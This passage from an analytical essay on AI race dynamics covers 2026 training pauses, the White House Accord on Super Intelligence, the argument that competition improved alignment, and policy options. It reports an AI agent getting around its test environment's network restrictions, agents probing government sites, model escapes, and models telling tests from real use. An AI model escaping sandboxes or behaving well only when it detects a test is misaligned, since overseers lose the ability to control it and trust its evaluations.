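Washington's treatment of the companies is also hard to interpret. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. In June the White House forced two of Anthropic's models offline on national security grounds. This hurt the most outspoken company, but it restricted AI and did not obviously reward recklessness.

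With half a dozen large companies and only a few years of competition, luck would affect which companies succeed more than most differences in caution would. There is good evidence of competitive pressure, but so far very little that bolder companies have displaced careful ones. Managers who foresee such a result may also act on it long before it happens.

### Pauses, withheld models and the accord

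Companies have also held back voluntarily. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, stayed on hold after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI paused because an AI agent had got around its test environment's network restrictions on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*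 (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company permanently abandoned that training run. The same newspaper says that Anthropic, after escapes of its own, moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

In the simplest race models, no developer slows down alone, but OpenAI did so twice. It was responding to its own accidents, though, and a company whose systems are attacking outsiders has selfish reasons to stop them. The second pause ended on October 1. Pausing training for a few days or weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed.

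Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating more lasting restraint. Mills reports that many no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". That seems right, because the July attack came from an unreleased model, and a company can still use its best internal model to build the next one.

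Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei described it as only "a start".

The signatories agreed that by December 31, 2026, each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline without slowing the training of any model.

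### The case that competition has made AI safer

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has instead given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations, which another model then scores. Misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic over 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made progress, though he excludes xAI from this trend.

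He borrows a more general argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, a developer that stops for fear of the next step loses the chance to learn how to take it safely.

The argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. A model that lies to its users or deletes their files loses business at once, so competition works against it. Competition may not work against a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, because every customer may be satisfied with it until the catastrophe happens. Trial and error also can't correct a fault if nobody survives the error.

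Rinehart wrote in April, before the Hugging Face attack, and acknowledged that alignment might not keep pace with more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a falling score may partly measure how well a model behaves when it detects a test. The improvement happened during a race, but the race may not have caused it, since companies with more time might have built the same tools.

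### American and Chinese beliefs

Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown. He has blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating them, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. He is also confident of winning the AI race. After meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot". His administration named its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. On the day he signed a voluntary safety pact with AI CEOs, he also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

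In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team is less careful if it believes the danger is small and more careful if it believes it is ahead. Amodei reasons as that model would suggest, treating the American lead as time to spend on safety, while Trump treats it as a reason to keep going. If Trump is sincere, his view of the danger matters more here than his confidence in winning, which may be accurate anyway.

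His government has been less relaxed than his language suggests. It forced Anthropic's models offline and obtained the accord. It also created a task force that told companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

American accounts of Chinese attitudes often come from people arguing about whether to race China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having similar doubts. But Xi agreed with Trump to share information on the dangers of AI, and China nominated a representative to the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*. The Beijing newspaper, citing the state broadcaster, also presented OpenAI's escaped agent as a sign of real danger.

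None of this shows how likely Chinese leaders think they are to win, or how likely they think a disaster is. They might be overconfident, or they might be racing because they expect the Americans to. As in the two-player race with a 60% maximum risk, distrust alone could keep both governments racing, especially if each overestimates the other's recklessness.

### Policies and the conditions they would change

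Liability would change who bears the loss. Trump and others point to civil or criminal penalties as a reason to expect companies to make their products safe. But a company worth $2 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of a disaster that did $20 trillion of damage, and after an extinction no company would be left to sue. Liability works better for accidents like the July attack, because they are small enough for a company to pay for and may happen often enough for it to learn from them.

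Verification would reduce uncertainty about rivals, so a company could slow down without trusting the others' word. Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. But some evaluators have close ties to the industry they are supposed to watch, and Mills also doubts that anyone can audit thousands of partly autonomous agents in real time. It has become harder to see how models reach their answers, and access to a company in San Francisco does not let evaluators check a laboratory in Beijing.

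Sharing information about risk would bring developers' estimates closer together and make it less likely that the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In the earlier example, at least one of the five developers wrongly went ahead 58% of the time. If all five had acted on the average of their estimates, they would have wrongly gone ahead about 1% of the time with independent errors, and 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. But a report on risk can also reveal how far a company has got, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' positions often makes a race more dangerous. Incident reports probably carry less of this danger than disclosures about new capabilities, but companies also have reason to keep embarrassing incidents quiet.

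Agreed limits would change the payoff from restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development, and ABC News quotes the company's head of global affairs as supporting international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown. Sacks suspects the companies of regulatory capture (wanting rules that protect them from competitors), and he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Laws may also arrive too late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of political institutions to that of a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

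The main objection to slowing down is still that China would catch up. Suppose that American companies are nine months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, and the Americans have given up nine months of progress. At three-quarters speed, catching up takes 36 months, but the Americans give up the same nine months. However much they slow down, they can delay by no more than the size of their lead before Chinese companies catch up, unless those companies depend on copying American work and so slow down too. Amodei accepts that this limit applies to any slowdown among democracies alone. A longer delay would need China's agreement and some way to check that both sides were keeping to it.
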